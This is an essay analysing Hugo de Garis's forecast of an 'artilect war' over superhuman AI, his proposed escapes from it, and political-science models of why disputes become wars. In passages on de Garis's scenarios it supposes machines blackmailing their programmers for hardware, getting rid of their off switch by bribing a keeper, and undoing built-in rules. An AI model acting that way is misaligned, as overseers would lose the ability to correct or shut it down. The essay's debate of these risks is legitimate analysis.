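# Can an artilect war be avoided? Ways to prevent violent conflict over superhuman AI

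## What the artilect war is supposed to be

The artilect war is a hypothetical war between people who want to build machines far more intelligent than any human and people who want to stop them. Hugo de Garis, an Australian computer scientist, coined the term. He expected the war to break out late in this century and kill billions of people, a toll he called "gigadeath." He reached that estimate by extrapolating from the death counts of past wars.

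De Garis worked on the technology himself, and spent the 1990s and 2000s trying to build what he called artificial brains. His method was to evolve small neural circuits inside programmable chips, keep the ones that performed best, and join large numbers of them to control a robot. He set out the forecast in *The Artilect War*, which he put online in 2001 (de Garis, 2001) and published as a printed book in 2005. His short 2008 conference paper of the same title condenses the argument and changes the ending. He wrote it while starting a four-year project in China to build an artificial brain from 15,000 evolved circuits.

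After about ten years of indecision, de Garis sided with the builders, whom he calls Cosmists, though part of him stayed with the opponents, whom he calls Terrans. In the book he calls himself a Terran in public and a Cosmist in private, and says he feels "schizophrenic" about it. According to a summary of a much later interview, Lifeboat Foundation's *Are We the Bootloader for Superintelligence?*, he is still torn and doubts that people can guarantee lasting control over self-improving machines.

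### The machine and the three camps

"Artilect" is short for "artificial intellect". De Garis uses the word for a machine that could process information vastly faster than a human brain. He estimates that the brain has about 10¹¹ neurons, each with about 10⁴ connections, and that each connection carries at most 10 bits a second, for a total of 10¹⁶ bits a second. A hand-held object contains around 10²⁴ atoms. If each atom stored one bit and could flip in a millionth of a billionth of a second, the object would process roughly 10⁴⁰ bits a second, a trillion trillion times the brain's rate. An artilect the size of an asteroid would be another trillion times faster.

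De Garis concedes that raw speed isn't intelligence. The best supercomputers of 2008 were already close to his figure for the brain but were nowhere near as clever as a person. He expected neuroscience to supply what was missing. He also expected memory of one bit per atom by about 2020, which did not happen. But the political argument doesn't depend on the huge numbers, only on machines outclassing people by enough that people could no longer overrule them.

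De Garis's Cosmists want artilects built even at the risk that artilects wipe out humanity. He thinks the strongest reason is scale. People live about eighty years in a universe billions of years old and will never reach or understand most of it, but an artilect might. He imagines a visitor with godlike powers who comes to Earth three billion years ago, finds only bacteria, and alters their DNA so that they can never evolve into plants, people or Beethoven. De Garis thinks we should see that as a tragedy, even though the creatures that did evolve ate bacteria in astronomical numbers. In his view, refusing to build artilects would be the same act, with humans in the place of the bacteria. The comparison has an obvious gap, because bacteria can't mind being eaten. He adds that Cosmism could serve scientists as a religion, with a god they can believe in because they would be building it, and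 that striving past every limit is human nature.

He also counts economic and military momentum as Cosmist arguments. He argues that nobody will be able to stop the industry once millions of jobs depend on smart machines, and that neither the US nor China will let the other have better robot soldiers. Both are forecasts that artilects will be built, and neither gives a reason to want them. A Terran could accept both and still find artilects horrifying.

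Terrans want artilects never to be built, and their case starts from self-defence. A jury will forgive someone for shooting a burglar who is murdering a family, and Terrans will apply the same reasoning to the species, killing a few million Cosmists if necessary. Their case also rests on an argument about prediction that de Garis, as a builder, finds very hard to answer. He thinks engineers can only make something as complex as a brain by mutating designs, testing them and keeping the winners, which produces a working machine that no one understands. So nobody can say beforehand how it will treat people, and any probability the Cosmists put on disaster is a guess. Testing doesn't solve the problem, because testing a machine cleverer than its testers is itself dangerous. Engineers build today's leading AI systems by adjusting the connections in a very large network until its outputs improve,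 rather than by evolution. But they still can't reliably tell how the system will behave by examining its insides, so the Terran argument still applies.

The Cosmists would also be risking the lives of billions of people who never consented. Moving the experiment to another planet wouldn't fix this, since an artilect that killed its makers there could still come to Earth.

Cyborgs want to become artilects by adding machine parts to their brains. They want to have the experience themselves instead of watching a machine have it, and some hope that if everyone converts, nobody will be left to fight. De Garis thought this naive because people would not all convert at the same speed. He estimated that an implant of just a few cubic millimetres would have far more computing capacity than the brain around it. Terrans would see its owner as an artilect in human disguise, and would fear a neighbour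 they couldn't identify by sight more than a machine in a laboratory. In the 2008 paper, de Garis expects the spread of Cyborgs to bring the war closer.

De Garis admits that he picked labels that flatter the Cosmists, and that he exaggerated the divide for effect, when most people are part Cosmist and part Terran. His evidence that people would split evenly is thin. He asked lecture audiences to vote on whether to build artilects despite the risk of extermination, and they divided somewhere between 40/60 and 60/40. But these were people who had chosen to attend a talk by someone who built artificial brains. De Garis himself expected most of the public to side with the Terrans once the danger felt real.

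### From household robots to war

The sequence starts with companies selling robots that clean, teach and hold conversations. Each year's model is smarter than the last. Owners notice that the machines are catching up with them and start asking how far the companies mean to go. The debate spreads from specialists to sermons and local political meetings. In de Garis's 2008 version, political parties form along Cosmist, Terran and Cyborg lines, and the language of the debate becomes cruder.

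Violence then begins on the fringe. Terran groups sabotage the companies, arsonists burn robot factories, and assassins kill chief executives. Laboratories hire bodyguards for their best researchers. In the book, de Garis expects the public to keep grudgingly accepting the machines despite this, as long as the machines themselves hurt nobody.

In his 2001 account, an incident changes their minds, though he doesn't claim to know which. A household robot might poison its owners, or soldier robots might slip out of control. A jolt to the stock market might put millions out of work, or a network of machines might blackmail its programmers for more hardware. Public demand for a ban grows with the severity of the incident, and the United Nations tries to forbid machines above some safe level of intelligence. Agreement comes slowly because the world economy by then depends on these machines. Some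 countries hold out, such as Japan, which he pictures as too dependent on robot exports to stop while Korea or China might carry on.

The most committed Cosmists then go underground, or move to countries that have no ban or enforce it badly. Terran governments dismiss them from universities and spy on them at home, and may embargo the countries that shelter them. Further accidents in those countries persuade their governments to change sides, until every state on Earth is officially Terran and the remaining Cosmists have nowhere left to work.

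The two versions differ from here. In the 2001 version, a secret Cosmist society sends a few hundred people to an asteroid, using a mining company or a religious order as cover. There they build artilects and a weapon better than any on Earth. When the Terrans eventually find out and threaten to destroy the colony, the colonists reveal their weapon. De Garis compares the standoff to the balance of nuclear terror between the United States and the Soviet Union, but in his scenario the balance fails. He says the whole episode is speculation and invites readers to invent a better one.

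In de Garis's 2008 version, the war starts because the Terrans face a deadline, not because of an incident, a ban or an asteroid. Once artilects exist, no human army could beat them, so the Terrans have to act while their enemies are still only people. They seize a world government, which de Garis expects to exist by the middle of the century, and begin a global purge of Cosmists and Cyborgs. The Cosmists, who have been following the Terran debate and have armed themselves, hit back at once.

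The difference affects how the war might be prevented. In the first version, the world agrees to stop but fails to enforce the agreement, so prevention means working on enforcement and on what happens to the people a ban defeats. In the second, there is no agreement, and the danger is that one side believes its last chance is passing. The world government fits awkwardly into both versions. In the book's glossary, de Garis predicts that a global state will end major wars, but in the account from seven years later, the war begins with the capture of that state.

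The whole forecast also depends on a condition that is easy to miss because he put it in the glossary too. The "climbing time" is his term for the number of years between the first signs of real intelligence in machines and the point where their intelligence shoots upward on its own. If it is shorter than about five years, he writes, there will probably be no artilect war, since the two camps won't have time to form. Humans might then fight the artilects themselves in a "species dominance war", which he gives humans no chance of winning. He guessed that the climb would take ten years or more and start no earlier than 2030. It arguably started earlier, with the conversational systems that reached the public in late 2022.

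### Who stands where in 2026

Few people today call themselves Cosmists or Terrans, and the positions people do hold line up with his camps only loosely.

The nearest thing to a Cosmist today is someone who would welcome AI as humanity's successor. Richard Sutton, a computer scientist who shared the Turing Award for his work on how machines learn from trial and error, argued in a 2023 talk called "AI Succession" that people should prepare for the handover and not resist it. The founders of effective accelerationism, an online movement for faster technological growth, wrote in 2022 that they had no particular allegiance to biological life. The camp seems to be small, though nobody has a good count. The critics Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres listed a modern form of cosmism among the ideologies behind Silicon Valley's AI projects. Oliver Habryka, who runs the discussion site LessWrong, replied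 that he had never met a cosmist.

Far more builders want the machines for what they can do for people. OpenAI's mission, according to its 2018 charter, is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. The investor Marc Andreessen argued in his 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that slowing AI causes deaths that AI could have prevented, and he called this a form of murder. His language is as fierce as anything de Garis gave the Cosmists, but his argument is entirely about human lives. Governments also want national advantage. The United States titled its July 2025 AI plan "Winning the Race", and China's 2017 plan aims for world leadership in AI by 2030.

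De Garis might still blame these builders, because in his view the choice is binary and anyone who decides to build accepts the risk. The heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind signed a one-sentence statement in 2023 that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, and all three went on building. They would answer that they can reduce the risk, and that someone less careful would otherwise get there first. Whether or not that is a good answer, there is room for a bargain with them, because people who want cures and growth can accept a slower route to them, while someone who thinks one artilect is worth more than all of humanity has much less reason to accept a delay.

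The opponents disagree about whether a halt should be permanent. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, an American nonprofit, asked for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful systems. Its October 2025 statement calls for a "prohibition" on superintelligence that could be lifted once there is broad scientific consensus that the work can be done safely, and strong public support for it. PauseAI, a protest group, wants an international treaty on similar terms. StopAI, a smaller group based in California, wants governments to ban the technology permanently, which is the only one of these demands that is Terran in de Garis's sense.

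Elon Musk is something of a representative for the Cyborgs, since he has described the long-term aim of Neuralink, his brain-implant company, as a symbiosis between people and AI.

De Garis also treated as one two questions that people now answer separately: whether it would be good for something greater than humans to exist someday, and whether anyone should be building it now. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of a worldwide halt, is a transhumanist, someone who favours using technology to take people beyond their present limits. Daniel Faggella, who writes that the proper goal of AI is a "worthy successor" to humanity, also wants international governance before anyone tries to build one. De Garis's scheme would put the two men on opposite sides of the war, but they hold fairly similar views on what to do in the next few years.

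### Factions and states

De Garis defines the artilect war in the glossary as a war between two human groups over whether to build artilects. His story also includes a conflict between governments, which has different causes.

In the factional conflict, builders and opponents live under the same government, whose police and courts have authority over both. They disagree about what should exist, and their means range from votes and lawsuits to arson and murder. In the interstate conflict, one government fears what another will be able to do with superhuman AI, and no court can make either comply. The two sides don't have to differ in ideology, since two countries full of Terrans could still fight if each believed the other was building superhuman AI in secret. De Garis partly recognizes this, in that he expects governments to protect their weapons laboratories even when most of their citizens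 want them closed, and to respond to protests with more secrecy, because each fears that the other won't stop.

The scale differs as well. A faction with petrol and rifles can kill researchers and burn buildings, but killing billions of people takes a state's arsenal or something equal to one. Both of his endings supply that power. The asteroid gives the Cosmists years alone to invent a superweapon, and the coup gives the Terrans a world government. Without the asteroid or the coup, the gigadeath part of the forecast depends on existing states and the weapons they already have. The five-year condition doesn't protect against a war between states, because a government that thinks its rival is about to pull ahead already has an army, while a mass movement may need a decade to organise and arm itself.

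Each conflict can make the other worse. Opposition at home may slow one country and leave its generals afraid of falling behind, and a foreign threat gives a government an excuse to treat its own protesters as traitors. Ben Zweibelson, who directs the Strategic Innovation Group at U.S. Space Command, divides the present debate into three rival "AI tribes" and describes artificial general intelligence as the ultimate asymmetric weapon. He imagines a "phantasmal war" in which destroying a society's cohesion and its shared sense of what is real does more damage than bombs. If he is right, a state could attack a rival by turning that rival's factions against each other.

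## De Garis's eight ways out and why he rejected them

De Garis looked for a way to avoid the war in his 2001 book. The last of eleven questions he answers near the end is whether a catastrophe can be avoided, and he gives eight scenarios in which humanity escapes one. He had thought of giving them a whole chapter. He decided that none was very probable, and asked any reader with a better idea to write to him so that he could sleep at night.

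In four of the eight ways out, the Cosmists go into space. In the others, the Terrans win quickly, people live alongside artilects until the artilects leave, Cosmism dies out, or everyone becomes a Cyborg. De Garis rejected them mostly because of a few beliefs about how leaders treat risk, how many people it takes to build an artilect, and how fast the machines will improve. Some of those beliefs look much weaker now than they did in 2001.

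### A quick Terran victory

In the first scenario, the Terrans are a huge majority and kill every Cosmist before the Cosmists can organise. De Garis estimates that a few million people would die and calls this a "minor cost to humanity". It is minor only compared with a war that kills billions. Killing that many people for what they believe or might build would be one of the worst massacres in history, so it can't count as a way of preventing violence.

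De Garis doesn't expect a Terran victory to last. In his chapter on the war, he thinks a new generation of Cosmists would revive the artilect project in secret, and the two sides would fight again every few decades until the Cosmists won.

He rejects the scenario because he thinks the Cosmists, who work on the machines, will see what is coming first. By the time everyone else notices, the camps will be roughly equal in size and both will have had time to arm. This conflicts with the rest of the book, where he expects most people to side with the Terrans once they are frightened. In the space scenarios, he even describes the Cosmists as outcasts among a "vast Terran majority". He could still make a better objection, that a rich and forewarned minority would be hard to surprise.

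The two sides would have time to arm only if progress were slow. De Garis thought real achievements in artificial brains would not begin for at least fifty years, because engineers would have to work out and copy the human brain piece by piece. A reader objected that machines would improve so fast that the question would be settled before the two sides had finished arguing. De Garis wrote that this criticism had made him think more than any other. He conceded that if engineers needed only a few of the pieces, machines could escape human control in seconds and the dispute would become irrelevant. He didn't expect this to happen, and he thought five to ten years' notice would be enough for the public and governments to react.

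De Garis's fifty-year estimate and the reasoning behind it were both wrong. Companies trained today's most advanced AI on huge amounts of text and other data without first deciphering the brain, so his reason for expecting slow progress no longer holds. Progress may still be slow because data centres, power stations and chip factories take years to build, and nobody knows how far AI systems could speed up their own development without more of them. His five-year minimum for a war to develop, counted from the chatbots of late 2022, ends at the end of 2027.

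### Getting used to the machines

In the second scenario, artilects improve so gradually that people get used to them, nothing terrible happens, and the artilects eventually leave Earth to do other things. De Garis calls this "definitely a plausible scenario" but rejects it because he thinks Terran leaders would never let anyone try it. He says the chance that artilects would exterminate us may be remote, but nobody can rule it out, and the Terrans will accept only zero risk when the whole species is at stake.

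That is a claim about how leaders behave, and leaders have often behaved differently. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists on the Manhattan Project considered whether the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. The novelist Pearl Buck later interviewed Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, and reported that he would have stopped the work if the odds of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million. The exact figure may be wrong, but Compton was willing to accept some risk. Governments have since kept arsenals that could kill much of humanity for eighty years.

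War wouldn't eliminate the risk either, because the Terrans might lose. De Garis gives them about even odds against the Cosmists and no chance against artilects. Suppose ten billion people are alive, the war would kill two billion of them, and artilects, once built, would kill everyone with probability *p*. Letting the Cosmists go ahead would then kill 10*p* billion people on average. Fighting would kill two billion, and half the time the Cosmists would win and build artilects anyway. That would expose the remaining eight billion people to the same danger, adding 4*p* billion deaths on average. Fighting therefore saves lives on average only if 10*p* is greater than 2 + 4*p*, so *p* must be above one third.

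Someone who also cares about the people who would never be born after an extinction would fight at a much lower probability. So would someone who expected to win with few deaths. If a purge were certain to succeed and killed only five million people, the same arithmetic would favour it once *p* passed one in two thousand, which is a good reason to worry about anyone who promises a quick victory. But in all of these cases the decision depends on *p*, so evidence about the machines could change a leader's mind, which it couldn't do if leaders really accepted only zero risk.

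A common reply to de Garis is that the machines will turn out well. J. Storrs Hall, then president of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes advanced technology, argued this against him at a 2009 conference on artificial general intelligence. *Debate on AGI* (2009), a post by the technology think tank IEET, summarizes the two positions as utopia and the worst war in history. Hall could be right about the machines and de Garis about the war, because people would fight it beforehand, over what they expected to happen, and optimism would prevent it only if the Terrans came to share it.

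### Cosmism dying out

In the third scenario, early experiments go so badly that even the Cosmists turn against artilects. De Garis finds this implausible because a few setbacks won't deter people who think one artilect is worth a trillion trillion humans. He says a colony of a few hundred Cosmists could build an artilect, and it would be almost impossible to dissuade every Cosmist.

De Garis is probably right that a cause with devoted followers never loses all of them. But preventing a war doesn't require changing every mind, as long as the people who still want to build an artilect lack the means to do it. He thought they would have the means because he expected artilects to grow from specks of molecular machinery, perhaps in somebody's basement. Yet later in the same 2001 chapter he doubts that isolated individuals could get the equipment, and says the job would need a lot of planning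 and an organisation able to keep it secret.

A few hundred people may well be a large enough staff. DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose models came close to the leading American ones in early 2025, reportedly had around 200 employees. But it also had thousands of specialised chips. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, running for months in buildings that can use as much electricity as a city. Most of the best chips come from one Taiwanese manufacturer, TSMC, which relies on machines that only the Dutch company ASML makes. A secret society would have to buy or steal all of this without anyone noticing. A determined government would have a good chance of stopping such a group today.

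That chance will probably shrink. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computing needed for a language model to reach a given level of performance had been halving roughly every eight months. Diehards could also start from a stolen copy of a finished model. So although his few hundred Cosmists are a poor description of who could build superhuman AI now, that description might become more accurate.

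### Everyone becomes a Cyborg

De Garis finds the fourth scenario harder to judge. People might see their friends benefit from brain implants and follow them, until no Terrans were left. He admits he may have exaggerated the fear. He also expects many people to have their brains scanned into computers for a kind of immortality. He thinks the Terrans might find these copies less alien than pure artilects, as long as the human part dominated.

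But he didn't believe that everyone would agree to convert. *Hugo de Garis on AI* (Danaylov, 2012), the notes to an interview, reports his later prediction that a sizable part of humanity will refuse. Rich countries could also convert sooner than poor ones, which would add differences between nations to those between neighbours. To convey how the refusers would feel, the book describes a mother who adds a grain of artilect material to her newborn's brain. In de Garis's view, she would in effect have killed her baby, because the child would then spend only about a trillionth of its mental capacity on human thoughts.

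The best-known believer in merging is the inventor and author Ray Kurzweil. He predicts a world with no clear distinction between human and machine, according to a synopsis on Singularity Weblog of *Transcendent Man*, a documentary about him. Kurzweil and de Garis discussed the future of AI on a BBC programme, which de Garis recommends in his 2008 paper as a clash between Kurzweil's optimism and his own pessimism. Even if Kurzweil's world were peaceful, a war could break out before it arrived, while some people had merged and others hadn't.

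De Garis asks too much of the Cyborgs, though. Peace requires only that people who stay as they are feel safe among those who have changed, not that everyone convert. Few people fear a patient whose implant lets her speak again. The baby in De Garis's story is frightening because De Garis makes the grain so powerful.

Today's implants are far less capable than that grain. In January 2024 Neuralink put a device with 1,024 electrodes into the brain of a paralysed man, Noland Arbaugh, who learned to move a computer cursor with it. The company reported that he reached about 8 bits a second, which is less than de Garis allowed for a single connection between two neurons. The device sends brain signals to an ordinary computer and doesn't make its owner cleverer. AI has improved far faster than implants have. If superhuman AI arrives in the next decade or so, as many of its builders expect, people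 will have to settle the dispute over it before merging is an option. Superhuman AI might design much better implants, but they would come too late to prevent a fight over whether to build the AI.

### Escaping into space

The other four scenarios begin with the Cosmists fleeing to deep space. In the first, the colonists die. In the second, they build artilects, which leave the solar system. In the third, the artilects die out or kill each other. In the fourth, alien super-artilects arrive and destroy the artilects to save humanity.

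Most of these are strokes of luck that nobody could plan for. De Garis thinks the colonists would prepare too carefully to die of their own mistakes, and that the Terrans wouldn't gamble on the artilects destroying themselves. He also thinks the aliens would rather help the artilects than primitive creatures like us.

He takes one of them more seriously and says it "might just be the one that happens in reality". If the artilects left, the Cosmists would get their artilects and the Terrans would get an Earth without any. He still thinks it unlikely, because the Terrans would give chase. Billions of people on Earth would invent more than a small colony, and could eventually build a missile that accelerates harder than a human crew could survive.

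This contradicts his own account of the war, in which a few hundred colonists secretly develop a weapon better than anything on Earth. If Earth can out-invent the colony, the colony can't threaten billions of people, and if Earth can't, the colony might get away. He could say that secrecy gives the colonists a head start, but then the outcome depends on how long they stay hidden, which he has no way of knowing.

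The roboticist Hans Moravec described a similar future, but with a period of peace. Finney (1997) compares the two accounts in *Artilects and Cosmists vs Terrans*, a message about an interview de Garis gave to *Wired* magazine. Moravec expected the AIs in space to leave Earth alone for some time while their abilities matured, which would bring temporary stability. De Garis expected the Terrans to pursue the Cosmists, intending to destroy them. Moravec's peace would require the people left on Earth not to attack the AIs they fear, even as those AIs grow stronger.

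Companies have started putting AI chips in orbit, mostly for the constant sunlight. The American startup Starcloud launched a satellite carrying a powerful Nvidia chip in November 2025, and Google announced plans that month to launch two test satellites by early 2027. Neither project offers anyone a refuge, because governments and amateurs can track satellites, and missiles can reach the lower orbits, as China showed in 2007 when it destroyed one of its own weather satellites. Under the Outer Space Treaty of 1967, each government is also responsible for what its companies do in space. The chips, replacement parts and rockets all come from Earth. An orbiting data centre would be easier to find and attack than one under a mountain, and an asteroid colony able to make its own chips is far beyond anything these companies are planning.

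### What is missing from the list

One group disappears in each of the eight scenarios. The Cosmists die, flee or change their minds, the Terrans all become Cyborgs, or the artilects leave or are destroyed. The Cosmists and Terrans never negotiate an arrangement both can accept.

De Garis leaves this out because he treats the decision as binary. But the United Nations ban in his story is a middle course, since it would cap machine intelligence and let people keep their useful robots. One of his readers similarly suggested that engineers stop just short of the artilect and build only powerful tools. De Garis replied that the reader underestimated the religious pull of creating godlike beings. That may be true of committed Cosmists, but it's a poor answer for the many builders who mainly want the tools.

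De Garis makes a better objection in his glossary, where he calls it "creeping Cosmism". Nearly every institution will want slightly smarter computers to solve its current problem, so the machines will keep improving in small steps until some crisis stops them. Anyone who proposes a limit has to explain how it would hold when each step past it looks harmless and useful.

Slower development isn't on the list either, even though de Garis wanted people to finish the debate before the machines became dangerous. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher who edited a special journal issue on artificial brains with him, proposed a form of delay in a 2012 paper. He suggested building an "AI Nanny", a system somewhat smarter than people, with worldwide surveillance powers and a mandate to hold back more dangerous technology until humans understood it better. This would give people more time, but the Terrans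 would hate having to let someone build a fairly capable artilect first and then trust both the machine and its designers.

De Garis considered safe machines under other questions, but dismissed them. An off switch might work on an isolated machine, he says, but people couldn't shut down a network that their economy depended on without ruining themselves. A machine that wanted to survive would also have a reason to get rid of the switch, perhaps by offering its keeper a cure for cancer in return. He thinks a clever machine could get weapons through similar bargains. He also rejects built-in rules such as Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm people. Engineers couldn't reliably write such rules into circuits they had evolved and didn't understand, further mutations might remove the rules, and a smart enough machine could undo them.

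Most of this still applies. Developers train their systems to behave well and test whether they do, but they can't prove that a frontier system will never do serious harm. In 2024 a group that included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell proposed a way to get such guarantees: engineers would write a mathematical model of the world and a precise definition of harm, then check a proof that the AI stays within bounds. Nobody has come close to doing this for a frontier system, and a proof would only be as good as the model of the world it relied on. The proposal still belongs on the list because, if it worked, the Cosmists could build artilects and the Terrans would have much less to fear.

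The most surprising omission is world government, which he strongly favours. The global state he predicts, which he calls "Globa", would have a court to settle disputes and an armed force to enforce its rulings. Danaylov reports that de Garis still hoped for it in 2012 and expected the growth of the internet to spread a common language and culture and push the world towards a democratic global state. A court that both camps obeyed would be an obvious ninth way out, but he never explains why it wouldn't work.

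The religion scholar Robert Geraci offers a possible explanation for the gaps. In his 2010 book *Apocalyptic AI*, he traces the forecasts of Moravec, Kurzweil and de Garis to Jewish and Christian apocalyptic writing, in which a world divided between good and evil gives way to a transformed one, with no room for compromise. This resemblance is a reason to doubt that de Garis left out negotiation because he had thought it through, though it doesn't make his forecast false.

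### Would billions of people die?

In the 2008 paper, de Garis arrives at gigadeath by extending a graph of war deaths to the end of this century. He gives one million deaths for the Napoleonic Wars, 20 million for the First World War and 50 to 100 million for the Second. If the toll grows at a steady rate from one million in 1815 to 75 million in 1945, it doubles about every 21 years. A major war in 2090 would then kill about nine billion people, nearly everyone.

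Small changes to the data change the forecast enormously. Historians commonly put the Napoleonic dead at several million, and starting from five million deaths instead of one million lowers the forecast for 2090 to about 1.5 billion. The graph also leaves out the Taiping Rebellion, a Chinese civil war that ended in 1864 and killed at least 20 million people. With it included, the worst wars were no deadlier in 1918 than half a century earlier. His other numbers are imprecise too. The book says that about 200 million people died for political reasons in the twentieth century, while the paper says about 300 million.

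Research on war deaths gives little support to a rising curve. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011) that violence has declined over the long run, and that wars have killed a much smaller share of humanity since 1945. In a 2018 paper, the computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested for a trend in wars between states from 1823 to 2003. He found that the two world wars and the long peace after them could have occurred by chance even if the underlying risk of war never changed. The peace would have to last another 100 to 140 years to count as statistical evidence of a real improvement. This weakens Pinker's claim, but it doesn't support de Garis either, since his argument needs a rising trend. Still, war sizes vary so widely that a war much worse than any so far could happen without any trend.

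Other AI researchers have been ruder about the forecast without testing it. Knowledge (XXG)'s *Hugo de Garis*, a copy of a Wikipedia article, quotes Chris Malcolm, who called it "entertaining science fiction horror stories", and Kevin Warwick, who called it a "hellish nightmare" of the kind found in films. Warwick had electrodes implanted in his own arm in 2002, so he was unlikely to be a Terran. Comparing the forecast to fiction doesn't show that a war is unlikely.

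Existing nuclear weapons provide a much better argument for gigadeath. In 2022 Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* that soot from a full nuclear war between the United States and Russia could block enough sunlight to starve more than five billion people. Other scientists dispute how much soot would reach the upper atmosphere and how long it would stay there. Still, billions could die if nuclear-armed governments join the fight, even though de Garis's graph gives no reason to expect that.

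## What makes a dispute turn into a war

High stakes, which de Garis uses to explain the artilect war, don't explain why two sides fight instead of settling. People often disagree about things they care deeply about without killing each other, and governments that hate each other are at peace most of the time.

In *Rationalist Explanations for War*, the political scientist James Fearon (1995) starts from the fact that war is wasteful. Whatever the outcome, both sides would have been better off agreeing to it beforehand and avoiding the deaths, even if the winner thinks the war was worth it. To explain a war, we therefore need to know why the two sides couldn't find a deal they both preferred, not just why each had reasons to fight. Fearon asks why rational leaders might go to war even when they take all of its harm into account. He leaves out irrational leaders and leaders who enjoy the benefits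 of a war while other people suffer the harm, although he thinks the second kind matter a great deal in practice.

### The range of possible deals

Suppose two sides dispute something worth 1 to each of them. They have even odds of winning a war, and each would lose 0.1 by fighting, even if it won. War is then worth 0.5 − 0.1 = 0.4 to each side, so both prefer any split that gives each of them between 0.4 and 0.6.

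More generally, if side A would win with probability *p*, it will accept any share above *p* minus its own losses from fighting. Side B will let A have any share below *p* plus B's losses from fighting. The bargaining range between those two points is as wide as the two sides' losses combined, so a more destructive war leaves more room for compromise. The deal needn't be fair, though. If A would win nine times out of ten and each side would lose 0.1 by fighting, the range runs from 0.8 to 1, and B gets at most a fifth.

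Fearon measures the cost of war against the value of the prize. De Garis's most committed Cosmists think one artilect is worth a trillion trillion human lives, so to them ten billion deaths would be about a hundred-trillionth of the prize, or practically nothing. But as long as the Terrans still mind the cost, there is a range of deals that both sides would prefer to war. If the odds are even and the cost of war is 0.1 of the prize for the Terrans and zero for the Cosmists, both sides would accept any deal that gives the Cosmists between 0.5 and 0.6 of the prize. That range favours the Cosmists because they care less about the deaths.

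Fearon gives three reasons why two sides may fail to reach such a deal. They may hide or lie about what they know, they may be unable to trust each other to keep the deal, or the prize may be impossible to divide. He finds the last reason the least convincing.

### Secrets and bluffs

If both sides are certain they will win, each values war at 0.9, and no split can give them both that much. Fearon argues that rational leaders with the same evidence should agree on the odds. If they don't, one of them must know something the other doesn't. They could avoid the war by sharing what they know, but they often have good reasons not to.

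In 1904 Russian leaders were almost certain they could beat Japan, and turned down its offers of compromise. Japan's chief of staff thought his forces had about a 50 percent chance of winning if they attacked immediately. The Japanese had much better intelligence about Russian weaknesses, and they knew how far their own army had improved. But the Russians would have had no reason to believe Japanese claims of strength, and Japan would have ruined its plan of attack by explaining it.

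Warnings are also hard to believe. In July 1914, Russia told Germany that it would not tolerate an attack on Serbia, and a senior German official predicted "some blustering in St. Petersburg". A bluffing government would have said the same thing. Leaders can make a threat more believable by doing something a bluffer would be reluctant to do, such as mobilising troops, but that can make war more likely.

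AI makes both problems worse. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) points out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, and that measurements of what it can do are often wrong. It adds that one side might enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already broken into its computers. The rival would be in Japan's position in 1904, because it couldn't prove its advantage without showing the other side which security holes to close.

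Still, openness doesn't always bring peace. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) uses Britain before the Second World War as a counterexample. Through the 1930s, Britain made concessions partly because it didn't know how much Hitler wanted. It went to war after it became confident that he wanted more than it would ever give. Similarly, an opponent of AI would not be reassured to learn that a company's leaders really would accept human extinction.

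### Deals that nobody can enforce

A prize that can't be divided can give one side a reason to fight. In the earlier example with even odds, if one side must get everything, the other gets 0 and will fight because it can expect 0.4 from fighting. Fearon argues that the two sides can usually avoid this, since most disputes involve several issues and the sides can usually pay each other, take turns or draw lots. He notes that Mafia families have apparently used lotteries to share out construction contracts without a war.

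Powell takes the point about lotteries further. If the two sides toss a coin for the prize, each can expect 0.5, which is better than the 0.4 it could expect from war. War is also a lottery, but one that harms both sides. So a peaceful deal exists even when the prize can't be divided. But once the coin has landed, the loser has nothing and could still expect 0.4 from fighting. Powell compares this to arbitration, which saves the parties their legal fees only if the loser can't go to court anyway. In his view, what looks like a problem of indivisibility is really a commitment problem, because neither side can bind itself to accept a loss.

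Commitment problems are most dangerous when power is shifting. Suppose the Terrans would win a war this decade with probability 0.6, but only with probability 0.1 next decade, when the Cosmists will have far better machines. Control over AI is worth 1 in each decade, and whoever wins a war now controls it in both. After subtracting the 0.1 lost by fighting, war now is worth 2 × 0.6 − 0.1 = 1.1 to the Terrans. If they keep the peace, the Cosmists can give them at most full control this decade, which is worth 1. Next decade, fighting would be worth only 0.1 − 0.1 = 0 to the Terrans, so the Cosmists could take back all control without provoking a war. Peace is therefore worth at most 1 to the Terrans, less than the 1.1 they expect from war, so they attack.

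Both sides would prefer a deal to war. If the Cosmists gave up everything this decade and left the Terrans a share of 0.2 in the next, the Terrans would get 1.2 and the Cosmists 0.8. In a war now, the Cosmists could expect only 2 × 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.7. Any guaranteed share above 0.1 next decade would satisfy the Terrans. But by then the Cosmists will have no reason to give it to them, and the Terrans know this in advance, so war can happen even if nobody is lying or mistaken. Fearon argues that the declining side fears the peace it will have to accept later rather than a later attack.

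The example depends on several conditions:

- The shift has to be large. If the Terrans' chances fell to 0.3 instead of 0.1, they could still get 0.2 by fighting next decade. The Cosmists would have to leave them that much, and peace could be worth up to 1.2.
- The Terrans have to be fairly sure that it's coming. If there were a 50 percent chance that their odds would stay at 0.6, peace could be worth up to 1.25.
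- Victory has to last. If winning settled only this decade, war now would be worth just 0.5. De Garis doesn't expect a Terran victory to last, which is a good reason for Terrans not to start a war.

The Cosmists' power to dictate next decade's terms also helps cause the war here. But Powell shows that a large enough shift in power causes war whoever sets the terms. The shift is large enough when what the rising side could win by fighting grows by more than the two sides together would save by staying at peace.

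He finds the same mechanism when striking first brings a big advantage, since a side that holds back gives that advantage to its enemy. It also appears when the disputed thing is itself a source of power. A country that gives up a mountain pass, for example, will be weaker in the next negotiation. If each concession changes the balance only slightly, the stronger side can keep asking for a little more and the weaker side will keep agreeing. A sudden jump in power can make the weaker side fight instead.

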